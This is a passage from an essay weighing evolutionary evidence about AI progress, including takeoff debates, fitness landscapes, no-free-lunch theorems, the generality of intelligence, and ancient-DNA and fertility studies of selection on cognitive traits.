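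Ngo answered that the two descriptions are roughly equivalent. Because culture is eventually very useful for fitness, one can say either that evolution was not optimising for culture or that it was optimising badly for fitness. Earlier in the discussion he had proposed a thought experiment in which people repeatedly breed the monkeys that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano's argument implies that these monkeys would advance much more smoothly than our ancestors did, while Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking they would not. The experiment isolates the disagreement well, though nobody can run it. Ngo was not very confident in any of this. Another commenter calculated from Ngo's own figures that there was roughly an 85 per cent chance that at least one of the two steps fails (1 − 0.5 × 0.3). Ngo replied that he had still moved only a little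 towards expecting a fast takeoff, because so many other considerations bear on the question.

Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's essay in a written exchange in 2021. He conceded that progress towards general ability should look at least somewhat different when people select for it. But he thought Christiano had not explained how design effort related to ability in human evolution, or how that relation would change in AI. He complained that Christiano had found a reason why the human case might be different and then gone back to assuming that progress is smooth. In Yudkowsky's view, the human case is still evidence about which designs are possible. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting other hominins produced a brain that could also do nuclear physics, and it did so by adding relatively few genes to an ape. He concluded that some small change to a chimpanzee-like mind must make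 many new abilities possible at once, whatever selection was favouring at the time.

The two arguments are more compatible than they look, because Yudkowsky's is about which designs exist and Christiano's is about the order in which a search finds them. A design with very wide abilities may be close to a much narrower one, but developers who test for usefulness at every stage may still find many partly useful designs first. Christiano's argument therefore removes much of the support that human evolution gave to the prediction of a sudden jump in AI. However, it provides little evidence that the jump will not happen. That evidence has to come from the record of other technologies or from AI itself.

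### Human intelligence as a stopping point

The objection most weakens forecasts that extend an evolutionary trend. If brains grew because particular pressures happened to favour larger ones, the growth lasts only as long as those pressures do, and nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that they will persist. The objection does not affect the existence proof, which requires only that selection produced human intelligence, for whatever reason.

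The objection also undermines the claim, sometimes made by critics of AI forecasts, that human intelligence is close to the best attainable. That would be a reasonable suspicion if evolution had spent 500 million years maximising intelligence. But selection stops enlarging a brain when the harm to fitness outweighs the benefit, and a designer who can supply a machine with as much electricity as it needs would stop at a different point. The strong form of the objection adds that a population may settle at a point that does not maximise even fitness. Gardner, who defends the maximisation principle, treats the idea that organisms are entirely optimal as a caricature that observation easily refutes.

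Rejecting the evolutionary argument for a ceiling on intelligence does not show that there is room above the human level. Human intelligence could be near a physical limit by coincidence, even though selection was not directed towards that limit. Other evidence, such as the slow speed at which neurons send signals, counts against this coincidence. A critic can still argue that large improvements are impossible or very hard to find, but not on the ground that evolution would already have produced them.

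## Fitness landscapes and the view that intelligence is always specialised

Evolution may also have missed better brains because no series of small improvements led to them. Biologists study this possibility with fitness landscapes, maps from genotypes or combinations of traits to fitness, pictured as height. The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the idea in a 1932 congress paper. According to *Navigating the Landscape of Complexity*, he wanted to explain his mathematical theory in non-technical terms. Selection pushes a population uphill until it reaches a local peak, where every small change lowers fitness. The population tends to stay there, even if a much higher peak lies across a valley of lower fitness.

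Different environments have different fitness peaks, so no organism can be the best everywhere. Some critics of AI forecasts argue that the same is true of minds.

### How interactions between genes create peaks

Suppose two genes each come in two versions, a or A and b or B. Everyone in a population starts as ab, with a fitness of 1.0. Changing either gene alone lowers fitness to 0.9, but changing both raises it to 1.3. Selection removes Ab and aB whenever they appear, so the population is stuck at ab although AB would be 30 per cent fitter. Both mutations could occur in the same birth, but if each occurs once in 100,000 births, the pair will occur only about once in ten billion. Sex also makes it harder for AB to spread, because if an AB individual mates with an ab one and the genes are on different chromosomes, only a quarter of their offspring will inherit both changes.

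The valley exists because the genes interact. If each change subtracted 0.1 from fitness regardless of the other, AB would have a fitness of 0.8 and ab would be the only peak.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman studied fitness landscapes in which the amount of interaction between genes can vary. In the NK model, which *On Sexual Selection* (2021) credits to Kauffman and Levin, an organism has N genes with two versions each. Each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own version and on the versions of K other genes. The modeller draws these contributions at random, and the organism's fitness is their average.

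If K is 0, every gene has a better version whatever the other genes are. Selection can switch genes to their better versions in any order, so the landscape has a single peak, which *Getting higher on rugged landscapes* (2022) compares to Mount Fuji. If K is N − 1, changing one gene redraws every contribution, and neighbouring genotypes have unrelated fitness. A genotype is then a peak only if it is the best of N + 1 random draws, its own and those of its N neighbours. The probability of that is 1/(N + 1). Since there are 2ᴺ genotypes, the expected number of peaks is

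2ᴺ / (N + 1)

This gives about 93 peaks for ten genes and about 50,000 for twenty, so a population climbing from a random starting point will probably stop well below the highest one.

Real genes presumably fall between these extremes. In simulations with K between 2 and 4, *Predicting evolution and visualizing high-dimensional fitness landscapes* (2013) found that peaks close to each other tend to have similar heights. A population on a high peak is therefore likely to have other high peaks nearby, though this pattern weakens as K rises.

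### Ridges in many dimensions

A third gene can open a way out of the trap. Let C be a change that makes no difference to ab or AB, but turns A from a harmful change into a slightly useful one:

| | ab | Ab | aB | AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without C | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| With C | 1.0 | 1.05 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The population can now go from ab to abC, then to AbC and ABC. Fitness along this path is 1.0, 1.0, 1.05 and 1.3, so it never falls. Selection does not favour the step to abC, so that step has to happen by chance. Gavrilets, in *A dynamical theory of speciation on holey adaptive landscapes*, notes that the chance of a neutral mutation spreading to the whole population is one divided by the population size. A larger population produces more such mutations but gives each a smaller chance of spreading, so neutral changes accumulate equally fast in large and small populations. C does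 not have to reach the whole population, because A only needs to arise in an individual that already has C.

Gavrilets, an evolutionary biologist, argues that Wright's picture of peaks and valleys largely reflects our experience of a three-dimensional world. An organism with thousands of genes has thousands of neighbouring genotypes, and it is stuck only if all of them are worse. *Dynamic Landscapes* (2012) credits Ronald Fisher with an early version of this point. Fisher observed that extra dimensions turn peaks into saddle points, where the ground falls away on two sides but rises in another direction, as at a mountain pass.

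Gavrilets proposes a "holey" landscape instead, in which each genotype is either viable, meaning fit enough to survive, or a hole. If a share p of all genotypes is viable, scattered at random, and each genotype has L neighbours, a viable genotype has pL viable neighbours on average. Once that number exceeds about one, most paths from one viable genotype to the next can continue, and a connected network of viable genotypes runs through the whole space. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* describes this threshold. With 1,000 genes, the threshold is about one viable genotype in 1,000. *Dynamic Landscapes* reports that studies of RNA and proteins support this picture.

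But a ridge may not lead to higher fitness. The holey picture deliberately ignores fitness differences among viable genotypes, so it explains how populations can move far without crossing a valley, but not whether they will find anything better. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017) sketches a proof that, in a large class of NK landscapes, paths that cross the whole landscape with fitness rising at every step become vanishingly rare as the number of genes grows. This result excludes paths that include neutral steps, such as the step to C. Nobody has mapped the fitness landscape around the human brain, so we don't know whether the brain sits on an isolated peak or on a ridge.

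The fitness landscape also changes over time. If a new food source raised the fitness of Ab from 0.9 to 1.02 for a few thousand years, A would spread, and B would then spread among its carriers. The population would stay at AB after the food had gone, because going back would mean passing through an intermediate with fitness 0.9. Rivals change the landscape too. A faster predator changes which running speeds are worth the energy for its prey, and the prey's response then changes the landscape for the predator.

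A local peak is therefore a weak barrier over long periods, and even weaker for a designer. *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (Häggström, 2005) describes computer searches that escape local peaks by sometimes stepping downhill or jumping a long way. Engineers do much the same when they keep developing a new type of machine that is at first worse than the old one.

### The case that every mind is specialised

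The neuroscientist Erik Hoel used the moving landscape to argue against superintelligence in a 2017 essay, which he later updated for The Intrinsic Perspective. He contrasts two pictures of intelligence. In the "deistic" picture, intelligence is a single scale from rocks to a god-like AI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains a diagram of such a scale, running from mice through Einstein and onwards. In the "evolutionary" picture, which Hoel prefers, each intelligence is an adaptation to a small part of the enormous space of possible problems.

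To support this view, Hoel asks readers to imagine an organism that is fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, be hardier than a tardigrade, hunt better than a pack of orcas, and multiply faster than bacteria. We can define such an organism, but nobody could build it, because features that help in one environment do harm in another. Hoel thinks the same is true of minds, and that no single brain could play perfect Go, spot two matching pixels in the noise of a television screen, tell a funny story, factor immense numbers and plan world domination. He adds that specialists would outcompete any generalist that was only decent at everything.

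The technology writer Kevin Kelly makes a related argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, where he denies that intelligence has a single dimension. He argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, because each combines different abilities. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it put several thousand acorns, far more than any human could. Kelly expects AI to produce many strange new kinds of mind that are better than people at some things, but "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares this to the industrial revolution, which produced machines that together outdo people at every physical task, but no single machine that beats an average person at all of them. He admits that he could be wrong.

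François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, went further in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* and denied that general intelligence exists. He wrote that an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus and a human's in being human. He argued that a newborn human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because it has built-in expectations about hands, a mouth and a moving head.

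Kelly's premise about dimensions is plausible, but it isn't enough to support his conclusion. A car has no single measure of quality, yet one car can be faster, safer and cheaper to run than another. Similarly, one mind could be better than another at every task anyone cares about, and we could say so without a common scale. The sceptics therefore need a reason why improvement at some tasks must make a mind worse at others. Genetic correlations can impose such trade-offs on evolving animals, but Hoel and Chollet wanted a reason that would apply to any mind, and both appealed to a theorem.

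### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known version in 1997. It concerns search, the task of finding a good option among many by testing some of them. Averaged over every possible way of assigning values to the options, all search methods that never test the same option twice perform equally well. Häggström compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled deck spread face down. No order of turning over the cards is better than any other, because the cards already turned over give no clue about which of the remaining cards is the ace.

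A similar theorem covers learning. Suppose the sky can be blue or green each day, and it has been blue for 1,000 years. Exactly two sequences fit that history and cover one more day, one ending in blue and the other in green. If every sequence is equally likely, each colour has a probability of one half tomorrow, and no way of learning from the past can do better than chance. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) uses this example to show how strange it is to assume that every sequence is equally likely.

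The theorem needs that assumption, or something close to it. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint state that, for a finite set of equally likely problems, all methods perform equally well on average if and only if shuffling the values of any problem in the set produces a problem that is also in the set. They conclude that the kinds of problem people face in practice are unlikely to meet this condition.

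The philosopher Gerhard Schurz, quoted in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), argues that equal weights are strongly biased, not a neutral choice for somebody who knows nothing about the world, because they amount to being certain in advance that the world is irregular. Häggström's argument is a particular problem for anyone who wants to combine the theorem with evolution. If fitness values were scattered at random over genotypes, changing one letter of a person's DNA would be as bad as assembling a new genome from scratch. Every child is born with dozens of new mutations, so none of us would survive. Natural selection would also do no better than blind search, so it would not have produced the octopuses and humans that are said to be specialised. In reality, selection works because similar genotypes usually have similar fitness.

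Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, uses the theorems to show that a method's success depends on how well it matches the problems it meets. He says they should not be read as recommending that all problems be given equal weight. But he also warns that it is not enough to point out that some problems are more likely than others in the real world, because this does not reveal which method suits them. Someone who believes in general intelligence needs to show that real problems have something in common that one learner can exploit.

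Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, offer an answer. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so data with a pattern have low complexity. Random data almost never have a pattern, and fewer than one random string in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits. But real data from many fields can be compressed a great deal, and neural networks favour simple patterns even outside the field they were designed for. The researchers took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them as images, and gave them to networks built for computer vision. The tables had no spatial structure, but the networks still made useful predictions about new cases.

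Goldblum and colleagues also show that a general system can contain specialists with little statistical penalty. It can train many candidate learners and keep whichever does best on examples it has set aside. With enough candidates, one might do well by luck, but a standard bound limits how much luck can distort the result. If 1,000 candidates compete on 10,000 such examples, the winner's true error rate will, with 95 per cent confidence, be no more than about 2.2 percentage points above its measured one. This calculation ignores the computing needed to train a thousand learners, which is a real constraint but does not follow from the theorem.

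### Laplace's rule and degrees of generality

Hoel anticipated some of this. He accepted that the theorem counts all possible problems equally and said he relied on a broader "No Free Lunch principle" instead. Chollet cited the theorem itself as proof that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky answered him in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. He accepted the mathematics but argued that some learners are still more general than others.

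His main example is Laplace's rule of succession, a way to predict the next flip of a coin that may be biased. Someone who has seen M heads and N tails, and who at first thought every degree of bias equally likely, should give heads a probability of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, this is 5/6. Now compare the rule with a specialist that always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent, and with a person who looks for patterns:

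| First 100 flips | Specialist | Laplace's rule | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 heads, no other pattern | 73% | 72.5% | about 73% |
| 7 heads, no other pattern | 73% | 7.8% | about 7% |
| Strict alternation, ending in tails | 73% | 50% | nearly 100% |

The specialist is perfect for one coin, but after 100 flips its advantage on that coin is tiny, and it is hopeless with the others. Laplace's rule works for any fixed bias but misses the alternation, which a person sees at once. Yudkowsky places Solomonoff induction beyond the person. This ideal method considers every possible program that could have produced the data, gives shorter programs more weight, and would eventually learn any pattern that a short program can generate. None of these methods would beat guessing if every sequence were equally likely, but in the real world some sequences are more likely than others.

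Yudkowsky therefore thinks that intelligence can be more or less general. Humans, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon because the problem that human brains solve is broad enough to cover places where no human evolved. People would fail in a universe where the past was no guide to the future, but that hardly limits them in this one. As for a human brain in an octopus's body, he grants that the part that controls movement may be narrowly specialised. He still expects that people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they learn to fly aeroplanes.

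The example leaves out the computation and data that generality requires. Solomonoff induction is impossible to run on any real computer, and a rule that looks for more patterns needs more of both. With a fixed amount of each, a generalist may well do worse than a specialist, and the best recent version of the sceptics' case depends on that.

### Specialisation under limited resources

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence only seems general because people cannot perceive their own blind spots. One of the paper's four authors is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to lead AI research at Meta. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the best human chess player ever, although programmers can easily write software that beats him. They argue that he is good at chess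 only by human standards, and that humans are bad at chess because evolution never selected for it.

LeCun had made the same point on a podcast in December 2025, calling the generality of human intelligence "simply an illusion". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis said a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, and that with finite memory and attention people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both claims can be true, because Hassabis is describing what a brain could learn without those limits.

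They also give reasons to expect specialised systems to do better. A system that divides a finite amount of energy among more tasks has less for each, and the share approaches zero as the number of tasks goes to infinity. Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at each if the tasks compete for the same parts of the network, which is called negative transfer. Planning problems can be intractable in the worst case, but an agent built for a narrow class of them can exploit the structure those problems share. On these grounds they expect AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, to keep outperforming a system that must both predict those shapes and fold laundry.

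This trade-off is a good reason to expect specialists to outperform generalists with the same resources, but it is weak evidence about the level a generalist can reach. Suppose skill at a task equals the resources spent on it. A person has 10 units, so an expert who spends them all on one field has a skill of 10 there and none elsewhere. A machine that divides 1,000 units equally among 100 fields matches the human expert in every one of them. With 10,000 units, it is ten times better than the expert in each field. A specialised machine with the same 10,000 units would be a hundred times better still in its own field, so the trade-off still holds, but the generalist outperforms the human expert anyway. The numbers are invented, and skill rarely rises in proportion to resources, but the argument does not depend on either. People also care about a finite number of tasks, so the limiting case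 of infinitely many tasks never applies.

A reader commenting on Hoel's essay made a similar point, that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, though not perfect at any. The reader argued that there may be a boundary where every further gain in one ability reduces another, but that humans could be a long way inside it. Similarly, the speed of light limits how fast a machine can travel, but machines can still be extremely fast by human standards.

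Hoel replied that he denied only that the landscape of intelligence has a single highest peak, not that it has hills and slopes. He compared the reader to someone who hopes to make a universal tool by strapping a corkscrew to a sledgehammer, then adding every other tool. The reader answered that software does not work like that. A key-copying machine does not contain a separate part for every possible key, and a computer that needs to play chess can write a chess program and run it. The reader's comparison seems better for a machine that learns, though learning each new skill still takes time and computing power.

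### General-purpose models in 2026

In 2017 Hoel could point to separate AI systems for separate jobs, such as flying a plane and filtering spam. He also cited research by Julian Togelius in which no game-playing program did well across a full set of fairly similar video games. Today, a single general-purpose model can do research mathematics, calculations in theoretical physics, programming and computer security. Few people are expert in more than one of these fields, and evolution did not select for any of them.

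The change began earlier, in how developers build AI. Goldblum and colleagues describe how researchers once used different kinds of program for images and text, then replaced these with a few types of neural network, and increasingly with a single type, the transformer. In much of AI, generalists have replaced specialists, the opposite of the trend Hoel had described.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that some large models achieve breadth through internal specialisation, by routing each query to a subset of their parameters. That may be right, but a forecaster mostly wants to know whether one system can have many abilities. A model with specialised parts is still such a system, and so is a brain.

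They also doubt that models which generate text one piece at a time can handle long tasks, because errors build up. If each step has a chance e of going wrong, the chance that n steps are all correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 per cent per step, a task of 500 steps would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. The formula assumes that one mistake ruins the task and that the model never corrects it. But a model can run the software it writes, read the error message and try again, and it can check a proof line by line. The success of present models at long proofs and programs suggests that the formula is a poor guide to what they can do.

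A model can do all four kinds of work on a computer, and much of that work is easy to check, so success at it reveals little about physical tasks such as folding laundry. This success also doesn't show that a generalist beats a specialist with equal resources.

In a note added to his essay, Hoel concedes that individual agents can now do very well at many tasks without switching between separate modules, which he had thought necessary. He expects to see AI as general as a human within his lifetime. He still believes in his No Free Lunch principle and thinks "true superintelligence is impossible", but he explains in his replies on The Intrinsic Perspective that by true superintelligence he means something close to omniscience. He distinguishes this from merely superhuman intelligence, which he says Einstein had relative to many other people.

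Hoel's organism shows that nothing can be best everywhere, and the same is probably true of minds. This does not rule out a general mind that is far better than people at everything people do. Chalmers's AI++, for example, has to be only as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, which falls well short of omniscience. Goldfeder and colleagues do not claim that such a mind is impossible either. The goal they propose for the field, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", is an AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks they cannot do.

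Kelly suggests a ceiling near the human level, asking what evidence there is that humans are not already at the maximum. But selection was not maximising intelligence, so evolution gives no reason to expect a ceiling there. In chess, ordinary software already plays far above Magnus Carlsen's level.

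## Has human intelligence gone on evolving, and what held it back?

Kelly's suspicion that humans are already at the maximum would be easier to believe if human intelligence had stopped evolving long ago. A forecast that people will inherit ever more intelligence depends on it having continued to evolve. Evidence about the recent past comes mainly from skulls and ancient DNA, neither of which measures intelligence directly.

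### Brain size since the ice ages

After nearly quadrupling in the hominin line, the brain stopped growing and then apparently shrank. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives an average brain volume of 1,415 millilitres for 25 Neanderthals and 1,499 for 29 *Homo sapiens* from the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages that ended about 11,700 years ago. The average for more than 500 contemporary people is 1,330. On these figures, *Homo sapiens* brains have shrunk by about 11 per cent and are now slightly smaller than Neanderthal brains were.

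DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) dated the decline in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* by fitting a line with bends to brain sizes from 985 skulls from the past 10 million years. Brain growth sped up about 2.1 million years ago and slowed somewhat about 1.5 million years ago. Brains began to shrink only 3,000 years ago, give or take about 2,000 years, and they shrank fifty times as fast as they had ever grown.

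Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, objected that the skulls could not support such a date. Only 23 dated from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, and they came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China. More than half of the collection dated from the last 100 years. When they averaged the skull measurements within each century, so that every century counted equally, the bend disappeared. They concluded that human brain size had been stable for 300,000 years.

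DeSilva's team replied in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) that this method gives a century with one odd skull as much weight as a century with hundreds. They conceded that their lopsided sample might have made the decline look too recent. But the decline also appears in a simpler comparison of averages, which doesn't require fitting a bend in the trend. In their revised data, 136 Pleistocene *Homo sapiens* averaged 1,458 cubic centimetres and recent people about 1,300. In an older survey of 5,288 skulls from 122 populations, the average for recent people was 1,349, still well below the Pleistocene average.

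The decline in brain size is probably real, but its date and cause are uncertain. People became smaller, but DeSilva and colleagues cite an estimate that the loss of about 5 kilograms of body mass explains only 22 millilitres of the decline. They suggest that writing and group decisions reduced the demands on each person's brain, and they compare people with ants. The comparison gives their explanation little support, because larger colonies go with smaller brains in some fungus-growing species and larger brains in others. The sample also includes 165 Australian hunter-gatherers, who had no writing or cities, so it is badly suited to testing this explanation. Tattersall and colleagues propose that thinking in symbols needed less brain tissue than the older, intuitive way of thinking. But they date symbolic thought to around 100,000 years ago, and brains were still large tens of thousands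 of years later.

Even if brains did shrink, people need not have become less intelligent. A loss of 150 cubic centimetres is about one standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely individuals vary). If the correlation of 0.3 between brain size and g among living people were entirely causal and held over time, the loss would correspond to 4 or 5 IQ points. But there is good reason to doubt both assumptions. Women have slightly smaller brains than men and are just as intelligent, and Barras (2024) notes in *The big brain teaser* that Einstein's brain was smaller than average.

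### Selection in ancient DNA

Geneticists can look for selection more directly with polygenic scores, which predict a trait from many genetic variants, each of small effect. Researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of living people to estimate how much each variant adds to a trait such as years of schooling. They can then add up these effects for anyone whose DNA they have, including someone who died 8,000 years ago.

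*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such study. It covers 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the neighbouring Near East, and 6,438 modern ones. Migration was the main difficulty. If farmers from Anatolia replace hunters in Germany, thousands of variants change in frequency there without any selection. Akbari and colleagues therefore measured how closely each person was related to every other, then tested whether knowing when people lived helped to predict their variants better than relatedness alone.

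Over 10,000 years, the average genetic score for intelligence test performance rose by 0.74 standard deviations, and the score for years of schooling rose by 0.63. Assuming 29 years per generation, each rise averages about 0.002 standard deviations per generation. Nearly all of the rise happened more than 2,000 years ago, with little or no trend since. It was spread across many parts of the genome. The researchers had to remove between 449 and 1,056 regions of DNA before the signals for test scores, schooling and income stopped being significant.

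They checked for false results. Without the correction for relatedness, the score for height also showed an overwhelming trend, which vanished once they applied the correction. The schooling result remained when they estimated the variants' effects in East Asians, whose ancestry could not have produced the same error. It also remained, but only weakly, when they used comparisons within families.

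*Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* reports a similar rise in a score for general cognition among 3,244 ancient West Eurasians. But language-linked variants in certain fast-evolving stretches of DNA stayed at about the same frequency throughout. That fits the view that the genetic basis of language was in place much earlier.

Other parts of the world are much less well studied. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, tested 7,244 people from five regions and found 31 individual signals of selection, compared with 479 in Akbari and colleagues' study. A smaller sample divided among five regions should yield fewer signals, but such a large gap also suggests that results depend on method. Most of the variants behind the rise in cognitive scores are too weak to appear on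 either list.

Akbari and colleagues found no sign of selection on genetic variants linked to brain volume, so the DNA does not clearly show that selection caused the brain shrinkage seen in skulls. Either the shrinkage had another cause, such as diet or body size, or the test was too weak to detect selection.

### Selection in living populations

In living populations, researchers can measure selection by counting children, and they mostly find selection against genetic variants associated with more schooling. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, combined DNA from more than 100,000 Icelanders with a nearly complete national genealogy. Women whose genetic score for schooling was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children, compared with an average of 2.84. For men, the difference was 0.054, compared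 with an average of 2.73.

Price's covariance turns these figures into a rate of change. Because the score has a variance of 1, the expected change per generation is the difference in children divided by the average number of children:

women: −0.084 / 2.84 = −0.030

men: −0.054 / 2.73 = −0.020

Children get half their genes from each parent, so the average score falls by 0.025 standard deviations per generation. People with high scores also have children later, which slows the spread of their genes a little more. Kong and colleagues estimated that the average fell by 0.010 standard deviations per decade, or about 0.03 per generation, for Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990.

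The score explained only 3.74 per cent of the variation in schooling, whereas Kong and colleagues assumed that all the relevant genes together explain about 30 per cent. If the genes that the score misses have similar effects on childbearing, the true change is about 2.8 times the measured change (the square root of 30/3.74).

In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (2022), Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui studied 33 polygenic scores in 409,629 people in Britain. Scores that predict more education, higher earnings and better health also predicted fewer children, in two successive generations. In a blog post, *natural selection whats the effect*, Hugh-Jones estimates that the schooling score is falling by 0.03 standard deviations per generation, or about 0.09 after the same kind of correction.

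Hugh-Jones and Edwards (2024), in *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans*, found the same general pattern in 8,827 white Americans. They estimated a corrected change of −0.055 per generation for cognitive performance, equivalent to about 0.6 IQ points, and called this figure a guess.

| Population | Score | Change per generation (standard deviations) | Corrected for genes the score misses |
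|---|---|---|---|
| West Eurasia, past 10,000 years (Akbari and colleagues) | Test performance | +0.002 | not estimated |
| Iceland, born 1910–1990 (Kong and colleagues) | Schooling | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| Britain (*natural selection whats the effect*) | Schooling | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| United States (Hugh-Jones and Edwards) | Cognitive performance | not given here | −0.055 |

The modern decline in the schooling score is small, but more than ten times as fast as the ancient rise. At 0.03 per generation, it would undo the 10,000-year rise in about 600 years.

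The effect may not last that long. In Iceland it depends entirely on early births. Without children born to mothers aged 21 or younger and fathers aged 22 or younger, the score has no relation to the number of children. In Britain selection was strongest among people with low incomes and little education, and among older parents it ran in the opposite direction.

Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain this with an economic theory of fertility. Higher potential earnings make children more affordable, but they also increase the wages parents lose by spending time on childcare. In this theory, the second effect is stronger for poorer and single parents, while the two roughly cancel out for richer parents. The American data supported only part of this account, since selection was stronger among poorer and unmarried parents but not clearly among less educated ones.

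Schooling itself can also relate to fertility differently from the genes linked to it. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* found that selection on education ran in opposite directions in women and men. The direction of selection therefore depends on contraception, wages and age at marriage, which can change within a lifetime. A forecaster extending either trend for thousands of years has no good reason to expect those conditions to hold.

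### What a polygenic score measures

We cannot tell from the ancient DNA how many IQ points the rise in the scores was worth. In Iceland, one standard deviation of the schooling score went with 3.8 IQ points, so a rise of 0.63 standard deviations might be worth 2.4 points, which would hardly matter. But Kong and colleagues' way of allowing for undetected genes would multiply that by eight, to about 19 points, which would be a large change in human ability.

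One reason is that researchers estimate the effects in industrial societies. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* warns that genetic studies of intelligence measure performance in a Western education system. A variant that helps a child sit still in class will raise the schooling score, whether or not it helped people hunt. Kong and colleagues suspect that their score partly captures long-term planning and the ability to wait for a reward. Some variants may also work through parents, whose genes influence a child's home.

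Selection may also have favoured metabolic traits rather than cognitive ones. Akbari and colleagues found that the variants that raised the cognitive scores overlap heavily with those that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes. If farming made those metabolic variants useful, the cognitive scores would have risen as a by-product, through the genetic correlation that the several-trait breeder's equation describes. The researchers tried to separate the cognitive part of the schooling score from the rest and found selection on both parts, with no significant difference between them.

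Comparing the average scores of different populations is riskier still. Most variants in a score are only markers that people tend to inherit together with the variant that has the effect. Those pairings differ between populations, so a marker that works in Britain may be useless in Nigeria or in Neolithic Anatolia. Differences in environment can also bias the score. If one group in a study has better schools, any variant that is more common in that group will seem to promote schooling, even if it has no such effect. A higher average score in one population is therefore no evidence that its members are innately more intelligent.

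### The rise and fall of test scores

Measured intelligence has changed far more than any of these estimates would predict. Kong and colleagues cite an analysis in which average IQ scores rose by 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978, or 3 points per decade. That is ten times as fast as the largest genetic decline they considered for Iceland. Similar rises occurred in many countries and are known as the Flynn effect, after the researcher James Flynn.

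Selection cannot explain the rise in IQ scores. Three points per decade is about 8.7 points in a generation of 29 years. With a heritability of 0.5, the breeder's equation implies that parents would have to average 17.4 points above the population mean. That would require roughly the top 30 per cent of scorers to have all the children. This did not happen, and in several countries people with more schooling had slightly fewer children. Better schools, better food, less disease and more practice at abstract puzzles are plausible causes, though researchers disagree about how much each contributed.

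In some countries, including Norway and Denmark, scores later stopped rising and began to fall. Genetic decline is also too slow to explain this. At the rate of 0.3 points per decade that Kong and colleagues estimated by extrapolation, losing 2 points would take nearly 70 years. In 2018, the economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg studied the scores of Norwegian conscripts born between 1962 and 1991, and found both the rise and the fall when they compared brothers. Brothers inherit their genes from the same two parents, so younger brothers have no systematic genetic disadvantage, and something in the environment must have changed between their births.

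Both trends show that average performance can change by most of a standard deviation within fifty years while genes stay almost the same. That is a larger change than selection seems to have produced since the invention of farming, but neither trend is evidence about further evolution.

### Five brakes on the brain

If the human brain stopped growing, something must have offset the advantages of a larger one. Biologists and AI theorists have proposed several possible factors, only some of which would also limit a mind without a human body.

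The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses 20 per cent of its energy. For someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day, that is 400 kilocalories, or a steady 19 watts. A forager with a brain 10 per cent larger would have had to find the extra food every day, including in bad winters, which limits how much brain a body can support. All thinking needs some energy, but a household light bulb can use more than a brain does, so 19 watts is not a general limit on the power available for thinking.

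Large heads also make birth dangerous, and Barras quotes DeSilva on how exhausting it is to feed an infant while its brain grows. Both problems arise only in animals that carry their young inside them and feed them after birth. Yudkowsky doubts that birth set a hard limit at the present brain size. The evidence from Pleistocene mothers supports him, since they bore children whose brains would grow to about 1,500 millilitres, though the mothers' larger bodies may have helped.

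Shulman used the drawback of a long childhood to explain why so few animals have large brains. DeSilva and colleagues note that sharing food and childcare within a group may have supplied the extra energy that larger brains needed. Part of the limit imposed by a long childhood applies to any mind that learns from experience, since learning takes time or data. But the severe part, the chance of dying before the learning becomes useful, is specific to animals.

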